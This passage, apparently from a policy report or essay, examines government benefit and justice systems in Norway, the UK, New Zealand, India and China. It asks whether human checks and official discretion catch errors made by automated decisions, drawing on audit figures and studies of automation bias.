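Norway's labour and welfare agency, NAV, led a similar number of institutions into error together, without using an algorithm. Norwegian law required people receiving sickness benefit, care benefit or a work assessment allowance (for people whose illness limits their ability to work) to stay in the country unless NAV approved a trip. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, and European rules let people take such benefits to another member country. Where the two conflict, Norwegian law gives priority to the European rules.

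NAV applied the Norwegian requirement as though the European rules did not exist. If it found that someone had spent time in Spain or Sweden without permission, it demanded the money back, and in more serious cases it reported the person to the police. Prosecutors charged the people reported with benefit fraud, defence lawyers rarely questioned whether staying abroad was forbidden, and judges convicted them. When the government made the error public in October 2019, it estimated that courts had wrongly convicted at least 48 people, 36 of whom had received prison sentences, and that NAV had wrongly demanded repayment from about 2,400. Later reviews found more cases.

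A committee led by the law professor Finn Arnesen reported in 2020 that the misreading went back to 1994, when the European Economic Area agreement took effect. It faulted almost everyone who had handled these cases, including the ministry, NAV, the prosecutors, the courts and the lawyers, as well as legal scholars. In 2021 the Supreme Court acquitted a man who had been imprisoned over trips to Italy.

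People in all of these institutions were qualified and had the authority to object. If a caseworker, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge each had an independent 50% chance of overlooking the European rule, at least one of them would have noticed it in 15 cases out of 16. They all overlooked it because each relied on the previous person's reading of the law, and because the Norwegian statute seemed clear. In the earlier formula, the correlation between their errors was close to 1.

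From 2017, however, the National Insurance Court, which hears appeals against NAV, ruled for several claimants on the basis of European law. NAV was slow to apply these rulings to other people, much as the Australian department had been after its defeats in the tribunal.

The NAV scandal involved no AI, so it adds nothing to Norway's exposure as defined here. It is still relevant to the claim because it shows that a rule-bound state can make correlated errors without AI, so some of the errors that people blame on software would probably have happened anyway. If NAV had programmed its interpretation of the rules into a benefits system, the same people would have lost their money faster, but imprisoning them would still have required prosecutors and judges.

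### Would more discretion have prevented the scandals?

In most of these cases, an official did not need discretion to reach the right result:

| Case | Where the main fault lay | What the software did | Could an official have decided correctly under the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The government ignored the law | Calculated averages and raised debts | Yes, the law required actual earnings |
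| Dutch childcare allowance | A harsh reading of the rule | Helped choose whom to check | At first, but hardly after the court rulings, until 2019 |
| MiDAS | The translation into software | Decided who had committed fraud | Yes, the law required intent |
| NAV | A misreading of the rules | Played no essential part | Yes, European law took priority |

In Australia and Michigan, the victims needed an official with the time to apply the written law and the authority to stop a demand that broke it. This kind of human slack doesn't require wide discretion. An Australian compliance officer who asked the employer for payslips and entered the real figures would have been a model Weberian official. A state could therefore keep its rules uniform and still have people who can stop an unlawful debt. Giving officials broad discretion would be no advantage if the state cut those people.

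In the Dutch case, the law as the courts read it forced officials to take too much money, so discretion would have made a difference. Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence that rigid rules are dangerous in themselves. It is also the case where software contributed least to the size of each loss.

These cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Claimants, journalists, tribunals or members of parliament exposed all four, and a country without such people might have worse failures that nobody has counted. The cases were also chosen because they went wrong, so they are not evidence about agencies that automated similar rules successfully.

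Staff reduce errors less than the argument assumes. In Michigan, 85% of fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff took part. Part of that difference may reflect the kinds of cases that reached a person. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong, and a finding could cost someone five times their benefits.

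## Do human checks inside automated procedures stop the errors?

We can't tell from Michigan's figures what staff had looked at before they agreed to a fraud finding. A British case is more informative. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began one procedure with a human check in 2024 and dropped the check in 2025. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, published the figures in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

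### Payroll records and Child Benefit

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, the family has to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from the parents until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad without reporting it can therefore receive the money for years. To find them, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned the names of those who, according to airline records, had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

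Both departments knew that these records couldn't prove where anyone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a family that cancelled its holiday on the morning of the flight still appeared to have left. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

HMRC therefore had experienced staff check each match before anyone contacted the family. They looked up the claimant in the payroll records that employers send to HMRC and dropped the case if the person still seemed to have a job in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It concluded that 61% were not eligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit investigations.

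The check was useful but let most of the errors through. Of the 4,183 matches that staff investigated, 1,938 concerned people who had a UK job or later proved that they were eligible. The payroll check caught 527 of these, or 27%. The other 1,411 families lost their payments until they proved they were eligible, partly because payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or not working. The earlier calculation about discretion assumed that officials correct 60% of a program's wrong results. These officials corrected less than half that share, even though they were experienced and had a good second source. The National Audit Office gives no figure for the opposite mistake, where staff cleared someone who had moved abroad.

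### What happened without the check

HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit investigations for the full rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it hired temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgment, because a person may have gaps in their pay, a pension that looks like a wage, or a foreign employer. A company director can also stay on the payroll without being in the country. HMRC decided that checking payroll records was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension.

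Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. By mid-October, callers, journalists and members of parliament were complaining that families who had never moved were losing their money. HMRC stopped opening new cases and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler, less thorough version of the payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

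| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Cleared or found eligible after losing payments | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

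Doing the payroll check later could not by itself have lowered the share of ineligible cases from 54% to 38%, because both percentages are shares of all the matches, including the people whom the check cleared. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer search finds more people who went away for a while and came back. After the complaints, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which it believes explains the fall. Some people who really had moved abroad may have been cleared that way. But HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so the ineligible group may include eligible families.

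The check's value is better measured by the 5,327 families who would have kept their payments if the simple version had come first. They make up 38% of those who lost payments and were later cleared or found eligible. The other 8,829 would have lost them anyway, because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. That change protects people whom payroll records can't help, such as a self-employed mother who cancelled a flight.

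HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. A member of staff made each decision to suspend, following guidance. Officials therefore took part in all 14,156 of those suspensions, but without the payroll record they had little evidence that could have contradicted the travel match. Their check was similar to running the same program again. HMRC kept people in the process but removed their second source of information, whereas in the argument about rule-bound states, automation removes the people who check.

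Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody senior decided to take that risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC counted the wrong payments it had prevented but had no target for how claimants fared. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole didn't rise, but weekly calls about the scheme were a clearer warning, rising from 403 in late September to 2,156 three weeks later. The National Audit Office still thinks HMRC should keep using data in this way, and HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million.

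### New Zealand's mandatory reviews

New Zealand's mistake in 2026 resembled the invented heating-grant error. A law that took effect on 2 March requires the Ministry of Social Development to check, at least once every 52 weeks, that people on certain benefits still qualify and receive the right amount. The checks cover about 330,000 people a year. The law passed quickly, going from introduction to royal assent in just over five weeks, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026).

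The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2025) set out how the ministry would divide the work between software and staff. Software would send people the details on file to confirm. If they confirmed them, software would continue the benefit at the same rate. If they reported a change, a staff member would take over the case. If they didn't reply in time, software would suspend the benefit and, in most cases, cancel it eight weeks later.

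In this design, staff looked at a case when a client reported a change or asked for more time, but nobody had to look before the software stopped a payment, the decision most likely to hurt someone. The Privacy Commissioner had told the ministry to expect human oversight wherever inaccurate decisions were a risk, and had mentioned the danger of large-scale errors.

The first failure came from the wording of the law. New Zealand pays pensioners and many people on benefits a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating. The ministry meant pensioners to keep it even if they missed a review for another benefit, but the law didn't include that exemption, so the software stopped their payments. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives the final count as 16,270 people on the state pension or the veteran's pension, up from an earlier 14,862.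 The highest repayment to one person was about NZ$301.

Winter payments began on 28 April 2026, and on 30 April a member of staff asked why some clients had lost theirs, as Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* recounts from the ministry's internal review. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions, and each time they were told that the system was working as the legislation intended. Senior managers didn't learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, fifteen weeks after the first question.

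An official who checked each suspension against the statute would have approved all 16,270, because they were legally correct. To see the error, someone had to compare the statute with what the ministry had meant it to do, or ask why so many people were sending the same query. The ministry dealt with the queries one at a time. Officials with discretion to restore payments might have helped some pensioners, but they would have been overriding an act of parliament.

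### How 80% swamped the staff

The second failure affected people who had done what the ministry asked. Planners expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and a staff member had to handle each of those replies. Only around 46% of the reviews came back online, according to Waatea News, and paper forms took more work. Then a routine software patch disrupted the emails telling people they had a letter waiting, so more of them contacted the ministry directly.

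Suppose 3,000 replies arrive each week and the ministry has enough staff to handle 1,000, because it expects only a third to need staff attention. If 80% need it, 2,400 files arrive each week and the backlog grows by 1,400. After three weeks it holds 4,200 files, more than four weeks' work. The detailed design in the Ministry of Social Development's *Mandatory Reviews* gives people at least 20 working days, or four weeks, between the letter and the review date. Someone who received a letter at that point and replied the same day could lose the payment before anyone opened the reply.

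Staff slowed down, but the software still enforced its deadlines. The processing delays led to the suspension of 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed NZ$390 on average, and 11,990 people on supplementary assistance such as help with rent, who were owed NZ$140. The two groups overlap. Some people had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. The ministry could have avoided most of these suspensions by pausing the deadline whenever a reply arrived, even if no one had read it yet, but it would then have overpaid some people for a few weeks.

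At first, nobody could say how many people were affected, because the information was in individual files. Ministers assured Parliament twice in August that the reviews had not wrongly stopped any main benefits, but the ministry then confirmed that they had. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, apologised but maintained that his statement had been correct when he made it (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*). Staff went through 51,000 files by hand to count the people affected. The resulting count may still be too low, judging by the Otago Daily Times' *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended*, published days after the review.

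The high rate of changes also counts in favour of the reviews. If four in five people who replied had something to report, many of the ministry's records were out of date, and the old system of leaving checks to officials' discretion had missed this. Staff were not especially accurate before the reviews began, either. In 2023/24 the ministry assessed only 77.6% of clients correctly against a target of 95%, according to McCulloch's *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries paid incorrectly*. The ministry blamed complicated cases and the number of separate computer systems staff had to use. The government now wants to extend the reviews to more benefits. In *Modernising our processes*, Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises stronger safeguards and says the software is not generative AI.

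### Does the machine's answer sway the person checking it?

Staff in New Zealand had too little time, and British staff had too little information. Automation bias can affect even people who have enough of both. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to report. Students with an aid that was usually right noticed only 59% of the events it missed, though they had the same gauges.

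Students in laboratory studies have little at stake, and evidence about public decisions is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which people made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others that the same prediction came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The results don't support the idea that people trust machines more than human experts, but people may still defer too much to both.

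Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, 904 members of the public were more inclined to accept a poor rating for a teacher from an ethnic minority, whoever had supplied it. In the third, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more careful about discrimination. If they are right, officials may become less careful as they forget the scandal.

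Selective adherence can make a human check look better than it is. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 100 Dutch-born and 100 foreign-born parents, and reviewers clear 60 of the Dutch-born and 20 of the foreign-born. The reviewers have corrected 40% of the errors, but they have also introduced a disparity, because twice as many foreign-born as Dutch-born parents are still wrongly flagged.

Caseworkers sometimes reduce the racial disparity that an algorithm would produce. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to send an investigator. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that if the county had followed the scores alone, the gap between the rates at which it investigated Black and white children would have been 20%. With staff making the decisions, it was 9%.

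### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer harder to spot than a wrong number. *LLMs in Social Services* (2026) describes an experiment in which caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps, answered difficult but realistic questions about eligibility. Those without help got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

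With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, but only to about 76%. As the chatbot improved further, their accuracy levelled off because they kept rejecting some of its correct suggestions.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered an easy question correctly on their own, only about 25 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion, even though the other 50 knew enough to catch the error. An agency that judged its caseworkers' ability to catch the chatbot's errors by their unaided accuracy would overestimate it. Caseworkers who ask the same chatbot may also make correlated mistakes.

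Training doesn't seem to solve this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the ones who got correct advice throughout. The trial was small, and it had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But the doctors given wrong advice often accepted it, even though they had learned about such errors and had the patient's details in front of them.

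Both experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody lost a benefit or fell ill because of a wrong answer. People may be more careful when the case is real. They may also be less careful, because a caseworker may see fifty files a day for years, while a participant answers a short list of questions.

### Time, skill, independent data and authority

The strongest evidence that staff can catch a failing system in daily work again comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault fed wrong data into some of the risk scores for a time. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

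They could do this because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, which made it easier to doubt a score that didn't fit. HMRC's payroll check also worked because it drew on independent information. Employers and airlines send in their records separately, so a cancelled flight doesn't cause a mistake in a payslip. Independent data can even make up for inexperience, since HMRC's temporary staff found 5,327 wrong suspensions with a simplified check.

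The doctors in Pakistan also had independent information, but they saw it together with the machine's conclusion. For the payroll check, staff only had to find out whether the person had a job in the UK, which they could do without forming a view on the travel record. In a related 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted fewer of a computer's mistakes when they had to make up their own minds before seeing its advice, or wait for it. People also liked these arrangements less, so an agency that surveys its staff about the software might well remove the feature that helps them reject its mistakes.

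Money can partly solve a shortage of time, and a simple check is often cheap. If a payroll check took ten minutes, checking all 23,794 claimants would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. That would have cost little compared with savings of £60 million. HMRC had more trouble finding skilled staff, because it couldn't hire experienced investigators at short notice. New Zealand's ministry had a similar difficulty. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that new staff take about two years to learn its systems and the law, Newstalk ZB reported. An agency that cuts caseworkers when it adopts software can't replace them quickly if the software fails.

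The time that staff spend on a bad system is also easy to overlook. Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years observing an American child welfare agency for a study published in 2023. On top of their ordinary cases, caseworkers had to collect information for algorithms whose results were often unreliable, then do what the researchers call repair work to get decisions and paperwork back on track. The system may seem to managers to run well because caseworkers have nowhere to record that they are making up for its faults. A simpler tool at the same agency did improve decisions, but only after the agency had invested heavily in training and support.

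On 30 April, the New Zealand official lacked the authority to stop the 16,000 suspensions. Asking a question could correct one client's payment at most, and stopping all the suspensions required someone who could halt the software or get the law changed. Australia's compliance officers had faced the same limit under Robodebt, which had also removed their task of checking payslips. Agency staff therefore need to be able to hold back a single payment decision without a long justification, and someone who sees the queries from all the offices needs to be able to suspend the whole run.

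Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks that most agencies will not meet such conditions. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions by software alone, while others require that an official be able to overrule the software or take a meaningful part in the decision. Green argues that research gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask. He also thinks that the policies do harm, because they make it acceptable to use a faulty algorithm if a person is supposedly there to catch its errors, and because they shift blame from the managers who bought the software to the clerks who approved its decisions.

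Allegheny County shows that Green's pessimism doesn't hold everywhere. A check that catches a quarter of the errors is better than none if nothing else changes, but Green argues that a check also leads managers to release systems they would otherwise have held back. HMRC's experience fits his argument only in part. The payroll check helped produce the pilot's good results, and a government board approved the wider rollout based on those results. HMRC later removed the check without having to tell the board.

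Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice publicly and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The agency could do this by mixing cases with known errors into the files and counting how many its staff find, much as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scanner screens. It would have to repeat the test whenever the staff, workload or software changes, since HMRC could learn little from its 2024 results about what temporary staff would do in 2025.

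Checks of this quality limit how many cases an agency can handle. In its second rollout, HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team reviewed how each one was handled. It raised the number to 100 a week in April 2026. HMRC had based its five-year savings estimate on finding about 75,000 ineligible claims. At the pilot's success rate, that would take some 123,000 enquiries, or about 470 a week. HMRC plans to increase the number gradually as experienced compliance officers join the work.

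## Do states with more official discretion avoid these failures?

HMRC and New Zealand's ministry belong to rule-bound states, so their problems can't show whether other states do better. The fourth link in the claim is that states that leave more to officials' judgment keep people who can overrule a faulty system. A direct test would rank countries by how rule-bound they are and compare how often their AI systems fail. No published dataset allows this, because the existing rankings measure something slightly different and nobody can count the failures.

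### What the rankings measure

The sociologist Peter Evans and the economist James Rauch published the best-known scale of Weberian administration in 1999. They asked experts how officials in the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries got and kept their jobs between 1970 and 1990. A country scored points if, for instance, senior officials had to pass an examination and could expect a long career in the service. Singapore scored 13.5 and Kenya 1, and the economies of high-scoring countries tended to grow faster. But a ministry that hires officials by examination and lets them decide cases as they see fit would score as well as one that requires its staff to follow a table of rates.

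Rule-of-law indices have a similar gap. The World Justice Project, a non-profit, surveys households and legal experts in more than 140 countries on topics such as bribery and whether courts restrain the government. A country scores well if its officials obey the law, whether the law sets a fixed rule or gives them wide discretion. An expert survey run from the University of Gothenburg comes closer because it covers how far public employees try to follow rules, but it doesn't measure how much discretion those rules allow.

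Failures are even harder to measure. Public lists such as the AI Incident Database draw mainly on news reports, and few governments publish how many systems they run. Suppose two countries run 200 systems each. In the one with a strong press, ten fail and newspapers report eight. In the one with a weak press, twenty fail and newspapers report two. The country with the weak press would look four times as safe, although its systems fail twice as often. Norway, the Netherlands and Australia all rank near the top of the World Justice Project's index and all had a large welfare scandal, perhaps partly because such countries are good at finding their failures.

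Without a dataset, the best evidence comes from individual cases. India and China have plenty of written law, but their local officials have wide discretion in practice. According to FPRI (2024), an American think tank, most scholars agree that China's system for evaluating party officials best explains how local officials behave, including when they disregard central policy to serve local interests. Because both countries also differ from Norway in income, press freedom and the strength of their courts, their cases can show what officials do with a faulty system, but not how much difference discretion makes on average.

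### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India promises subsidised grain to about two thirds of its 1.4 billion people and distributes it through licensed shops. The dealers who run the shops are not civil servants, but like street-level officials they have the power to decide who gets food. Some recorded sales to customers who had never come and sold that grain elsewhere. In 2016 the eastern state of Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint for each purchase. A machine in the shop compared it with the record linked to the customer's Aadhaar, a twelve-digit national identity number.

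*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the reform, partly through a randomised experiment in 132 subdistricts with about 15 million recipients. A lottery chose 87 subdistricts to get the machines first while the other 45 waited. The researchers compared the grain the government sent to the shops with the grain households received, and treated the gap as theft.

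The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft. The average household received about as much as before, at slightly more cost and trouble. Households that had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand lost about 10% of the value of their benefits. Theft continued partly because the machine could confirm that a customer had come but not what the dealer put in her bag. If he took her fingerprint for 25 kilograms and weighed out 22, the records would still show 25.

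In 2017 the state also began using the machines' records to decide how much grain each shop needed. If a dealer had received 100 sacks and the machine showed sales of 80, officials assumed that 20 were still in the shop and sent only 80 more. A dealer who had already sold those 20 sacks illegally now had too little for his customers, and dealers passed part of the shortage on to them. Theft fell sharply, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

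The economist Jean Drèze and other critics objected, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that summaries of the study wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had cut theft. They were right that the experiment didn't show this. Theft fell when the state changed how it allocated grain, but the state hadn't introduced that change by lottery, so the evidence that it cut theft is weaker. Supporters of the machines can answer that the state couldn't have changed the allocation without the machines' records.

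Some shops had poor connections, and there the machine could run offline and let customers buy without a live match. Drèze and colleagues surveyed Jharkhand villages in 2017 and found that far more households went without grain where the check was online than where it was offline. The exemption reduced the harm from the machine's errors, but families got it because of a bad signal, and no dealer or inspector had to judge their case.

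The state had a reason not to let dealers make such exceptions themselves. A dealer allowed to serve labourers whose fingers are too worn for the scanner could also record sales to people who never came, and the two kinds of entry would look the same in the state's files.

### A rickshaw puller with a car

Officials in the southern Indian state of Telangana had explicit power to overrule the state's Samagra Vedika software. The state built it in 2016 to help the Hyderabad police compile profiles of people, and tried using it to check eligibility for food rations the same year. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the software searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to a claimant. Names and addresses vary between databases, so it has to estimate which records describe the same person.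 If a close match shows that the family doesn't meet a condition for a food card, for example because someone owns a car, the software marks the family as ineligible.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. In 2021, when he was ill with cancer, officials rejected the family's ration application because the software had confused him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, Bee traced the car's real owner. Officials then agreed that the software had made a mistake but still refused her, wrongly claiming that the family's income was too high. They also turned down Maher Bee because her family supposedly owned a car, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. She now buys rice at ten rupees a kilo instead of three, from dealers who divert it from the same ration scheme.

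An official could have prevented both errors. The state still required physical checks, and officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. But Bee says nobody came to her house, and the journalists found that officials often accepted the software's result even after claimants had proved it wrong.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. The software arrived only in 2016, so it can't have caused all of the cancellations. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered field checks of all the cards that the state had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. About 492,000 families applied. By July 2022 the state had dealt with 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. At that rate, it would have approved about 37,000 families in total.

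This figure does not measure the software's error rate. Roughly three quarters of the affected families did not apply, perhaps because they had moved, were ineligible or never heard of the checks. The state that had cancelled the cards also judged the applications, so it may have wrongly rejected some families a second time. If its judgments were sound, however, more than nine in ten applicants had lost their cards for a good reason.

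Jayesh Ranjan, the head of the state's IT department, defended the software by arguing that the old checks depended on officials' discretion, which he called opaque and a source of corruption. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, he put the software's efficiency at filtering out spurious applications at up to 95%, compared with 84% before. That figure doesn't count eligible families who are wrongly refused, like Bee's. If 20,000 ineligible and 80,000 eligible families applied, raising the filter from 84% to 95% would stop another 2,200 ineligible families. If the software also wrongly refused 3% of the eligible families, 2,400 would lose their food.

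Telangana kept the officials who could have caught these mistakes. But S. Q. Masood, the activist who brought the court case, says that local officials used to be able to explain a refusal and now don't know why the software made it. In *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, Rebelo (2025) found a similar pattern in the northern state of Haryana, where a database of families marked living people as dead and cut off their pensions. Officials there treated the errors as routine administrative matters.

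### Keeping the app happy

Local officials and foremen can also satisfy a digital system without doing what it is supposed to check. India's rural employment scheme pays labourers for a day's work only if someone uploads two geotagged photographs from the worksite through an app. Rebelo cites an investigation that found pictures of vegetation filed against workers' names in Rajasthan. The government also seems to have treated testing the app as a formality. Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at the civil society group LibTech India, asked whether it had tested the app before introducing it and learned that it had not. He says officials then ran a pilot at a single worksite.

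The Chinese Communist Party calls it "formalism" when officials just go through the motions, and it has campaigned against the practice since the 1930s. The digital version is "formalism at the fingertips". China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) describes village officials who had to keep up with overlapping apps and chat groups and upload screenshots to prove they had done their work. The party's study app awarded points for political reading, and users, or their children, soon found ways to collect points without reading. Lyu Dewen, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told China Daily that some departments ranked officials by how much they used an app, and that some apps would not move to the next step until the official uploaded a photograph.

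In December 2023 the party's internet commission told departments to stop most compulsory sign-ins and rankings, except in fields such as public security and emergency services. The habit has deeper causes than the apps. Zhan, Ma and Sun (2026), in *Technology, institutions, and culture*, found that rigid performance targets led officials in a town in Hubei province to falsify data and avoid blame.

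This can help residents, since an official who fills in a pointless survey at his desk spares them a visit. But the invented answers stay in the database. If a county's software uses records of home visits to decide which old people need help, even faultless software will pass over a widow whose visit an official invented, because the records show that someone is checking on her. Such errors can also be correlated across villages, because every village under the same ranking has the same reason to exaggerate.

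### Red codes for angry depositors

In the Chinese province of Henan, the failure came from officials' freedom to interfere with the health-code system. During the pandemic, an app gave each resident a coloured code that determined where they could go. According to Sixth Tone, red was only for infected people and those deemed their close contacts. In 2022 four rural banks in the province blocked withdrawals, and depositors set off for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Some arrived with a green code that turned red once someone identified them as depositors.

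The city's disciplinary authority found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names the two who made the decision, a senior member of the city's politics and law committee and the head of its Communist Youth League. Both held high posts in the city's pandemic command. Three other officials carried out the decision on their instructions. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the authority punished all five.

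The software had no fault, and the written rule about red codes was clear. Without the app, the city would have needed police officers to stop 1,317 people one by one, and some officers might have let a pensioner through. With the app, five officials could restrict all of them, so a bad decision by two officials spread the way a programming error would have.

Whether the episode counts as an AI system failure is debatable, but it bears directly on the fourth link, because an honest official would also need the ability to change a code by hand to correct a wrong one. Three weeks after the punishments, depositors complained of red codes again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports many of them saying that their codes turned green as soon as they rang the city's hotline. The city could evidently correct a wrong code easily if it wanted to.

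### Software that narrows judges' discretion

The fourth link also assumes that a state which leaves much to its officials will continue to do so after it buys software. China's courts are instead reducing judges' discretion. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, argues that the party has long regarded judges' freedom to interpret the law as a political risk. Judges must now search for similar cases before they rule. If a draft judgment departs from earlier ones, an alert appears and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders. In one court in Jiangsu province, judges described the software that drafts their rulings as offering "multiple-choice justice".

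*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares this with courts in the United States, Britain and Australia, where judges mostly ask whether an AI system's output is accurate in the case before them, and opposing lawyers can attack it. Chinese policy aims for consistency across the whole system. The state chooses the judgments the software learns from and may leave out controversial ones, and judges have little reason or opportunity to question the result. A recommended sentence can therefore match those of other courts and still be wrong for the defendant. The policy deliberately correlates judges' decisions, which reduces the kind of lottery that asylum applicants face in American courts but also means that a flaw in the chosen judgments affects every court.

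The best figures come from Shanghai, where prosecutors and judges use a system called "206". It suggests a sentence based on more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, found that cases took 23% less time with the system's help. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations that used the system, compared with 65.6% of those that didn't. The system also seemed to reduce arbitrary detention.

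But higher agreement doesn't prove that the sentences were better. The software learns from past verdicts, so it is good at predicting what judges usually do, and a judge who consults the same software is not an independent check. Wu and Lin also report that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the predicted sentence once they had seen it, even when the case called for it, and that the system lets everyone involved blame somebody else. Prosecutors may show the predicted sentence to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it.

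Courts in other cities are adopting such tools quickly. Shenzhen's judges use a language-model system that covers 85 procedures, and with its help they handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). A judge who works the same hours therefore has a third less time for each case. Dozens more cities are due to get the system. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for government by algorithm may be connected to attacks on the authority of judges, in China and elsewhere.

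### Discretion at the top and at the desk

Governments that face few checks from courts are among the most ambitious about AI. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers public administration along with industry and science. The plan sets targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, announced in January 2025 that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on a digital strategy that runs to 2027. Its government aims to automate all of its processes and become the world's first "AI-native" government. Neither plan contains evidence about how often the resulting decisions will be wrong.

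The plans reveal an ambiguity in the claim, because a state can give its rulers a great deal of discretion and its front-line officials very little. A ruler whom neither parliament nor the courts restrain can more easily take away a clerk's freedom to make exceptions than a Dutch minister can, since the minister needs a law and the courts may interpret it differently. In such a state, a software error could be as uniform as in any rule-bound one, and a wronged citizen would have fewer ways to force a correction. The claim depends on front-line discretion, and a low score on a rule-of-law index doesn't show that a country has it.

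### Why an official might not overrule the machine

Even where front-line officials still have discretion, as in Telangana, they may have good reasons not to use it. Suppose an official there thinks it 70% likely that the software has confused two people. She loses a month's pay if she approves the card and the family turns out to own a car after all, but nothing happens to her if she refuses a family entitled to food. If she approves, she loses 0.3 months' pay on average and has to spend time collecting the evidence. Even if she were 99% sure, refusing would still be safer for her. Some officials would approve the card anyway out of decency, but an agency that wants them to overturn the software's mistakes has to make refusing an eligible family at least as risky for them as approving an ineligible one.

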